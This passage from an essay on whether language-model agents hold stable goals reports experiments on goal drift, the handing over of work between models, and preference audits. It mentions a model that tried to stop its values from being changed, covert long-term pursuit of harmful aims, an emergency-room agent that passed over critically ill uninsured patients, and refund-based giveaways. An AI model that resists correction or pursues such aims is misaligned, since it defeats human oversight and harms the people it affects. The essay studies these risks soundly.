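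In two further tests, Menon and colleagues put different parts of the text in conflict. In one, they changed the goal in the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, after the model had pursued the old goal for 15 quarters. In the other, they left the system prompt unchanged and added a user message asking the model to pursue the opposite goal.

| Model | New system prompt against its own history | System prompt against a user's request |
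|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini | Followed the new prompt | Always followed the system prompt |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with and without reasoning | Followed the new prompt | Mostly followed the user |
| Qwen3-235B | Followed its history | Followed the system prompt less reliably than the GPT models |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning | Followed its history | Mostly followed the user |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning | Mostly followed the new prompt | Followed the system prompt more often than without reasoning |

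The same goal in the same words can therefore be binding for one model and weak for another. Gemini followed explicit instructions over its own past behavior, but it gave a user's request more weight than the operator's rule. Qwen largely resisted the user but tended to continue its own past behavior. We can't say how stable a goal set in a prompt is without saying what it competes with.

These results support the no-preference reading for assigned goals, since changing the text was often enough to redirect the agent. They leave open whether the models had other aims in their weights. They also come from short simulations with only two possible goals, and every model that took over from a drifting trader started from the same run of GPT-4o mini. A simulation of 30 or 40 quarters produces a long text, but with far fewer surprises than a month in a shop. The newest models in the study date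 from 2025.

### The costs of getting it wrong

If we credit an agent with a stable aim it doesn't have, we will trust it in situations where nothing keeps it to that aim. A company might test a capable model, find that it sticks to its goal, and then have it take over a cheaper model's work. The takeover experiments show how the capable model can inherit the cheaper one's mistakes. People may also look for a hidden motive to explain behaviour that comes from the last few messages, instead of examining those messages.

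Dismissing an aim that does persist causes different problems. If generosity to customers was a lasting tendency in Claude's weights, cutting discounts addressed only one effect of it, and Claude still gave money away through refunds. A harmful aim is a more serious worry. Arike and colleagues point out that secretly pursuing such an aim becomes much more dangerous if the model can keep it up for a long time. They cite a 2024 experiment in which a model sometimes tried to stop its values from being changed, without any prompt telling it to. An observer who had decided that models have no lasting aims would probably dismiss such behaviour as noise.

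The answer may also matter morally. On a popular theory of wellbeing, someone's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that if this theory is right and language agents have desires, things can go well or badly for those agents. They don't claim to have proved this, but they think the uncertainty is enough reason to reconsider how people treat these systems. Their argument depends on a contested theory and on a standard for desire that a sentence in a file might meet.

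An agent can hold steadily to a bad goal. Menon and colleagues also tested agents that ordered the queue in a simulated emergency room. The assigned goal was to put insured patients first, and the pressure was to treat the sickest patients first. An agent with a perfect drift score of zero kept passing over uninsured people in critical condition, who had a 20% chance of dying at each step, so only about a third would survive five steps of waiting. Most of the newer models drifted little. An operator would want an agent to keep a good goal and accept correction of a bad one, but a drift score doesn't distinguish keeping a good goal from resisting correction of a bad one.

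### What a preference audit can certify

A preference audit tests what a model favours or pursues before people rely on it. Nottingham borrows a distinction from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith between a "fully aligned" system, which doesn't misbehave on any physically possible input, and a "practically aligned" one, which doesn't misbehave on any input it will receive. No set of tests can establish full alignment, but an audit can support a claim of practical alignment if its tests resemble the inputs the agent will receive.

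The results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet show how much depends on this condition. In 240 runs of the goal-switching tests, it never scored above zero for buying the wrong stocks. If the runs were independent, we could be 95% confident that the true failure rate was below about 3/240, or 1.25%. That is a good result, but a rate of 1.25% would still give a 53% chance of at least one failure in the next 60 runs.

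Those odds also apply only to more runs of the same kind. When Arike and colleagues let Claude 3.5 Sonnet continue a history that GPT-4o mini had written, it did buy wrong stocks. Only the context differed from the earlier runs. An agent that works for weeks keeps producing new contexts, so an audit that starts every test with an empty history leaves out much of what the agent will encounter.

An audit in one context can therefore establish how often a particular model version behaves a certain way under a given prompt, type of history and kind of pressure. It can't establish that there is a goal in the weights, and a clean result doesn't show that the model has no other aims, because the prompt may be suppressing them. To make a claim about the weights, auditors would need to find the same aim across different prompts, histories and tasks. Even that would only cover the range they tested,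 and a task as ordinary as writing a school essay changed how Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked an AI's self-modification against a human death. Nottingham advises starting with a tightly restricted set of inputs and widening it very gradually.
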